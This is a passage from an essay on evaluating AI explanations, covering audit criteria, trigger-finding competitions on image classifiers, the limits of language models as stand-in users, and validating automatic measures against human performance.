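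Auditors are in a similar position. According to Stumpf and colleagues, the most important criteria for an audit are whether auditors understand the system and whether the explanations are faithful, are stable and cover enough cases. They consider the accuracy of people working with the AI, and their reliance on it, irrelevant to an audit.

Supporters of evaluation by use can reply that contesting a decision and auditing a model are also uses, and that researchers can test them directly. Researchers could measure how often customers who correct the stated problem get a different result, or whether auditors find a planted fault. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition like the auditing test, in which people used interpretability tools to look for hidden triggers that researchers had built into image classifiers. Participants found 49% of the triggers with the best tools.

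The reply only partly succeeds. A test with planted faults shows how well auditors find faults like those, but a real model may have others that nobody thought to plant. Customers may also deserve to know the real reason for a decision even if they can do nothing about it. For these purposes, evaluation by use has to include separate tests of faithfulness, even though the existing tests have weaknesses.

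Researchers can reduce the cost by having language models stand in for users, but the models may not behave like people. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language-model judges far more than they helped people, so a developer who tested only the models would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Simulated users could also lead developers to underestimate the benefit, as may have happened with the explanations of energy forecasts.

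Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest using automatic measures only after checking that they predict how well people perform on the task, and say these measures can't fully replace studies with people. Simulated users would have to meet the same standard. The insurer could use them to discard the worst of 20 versions of an explanation, then test the best two on its handlers. If the handlers' results differed from the simulated ones, the insurer would know not to rely on simulated users for the next version.
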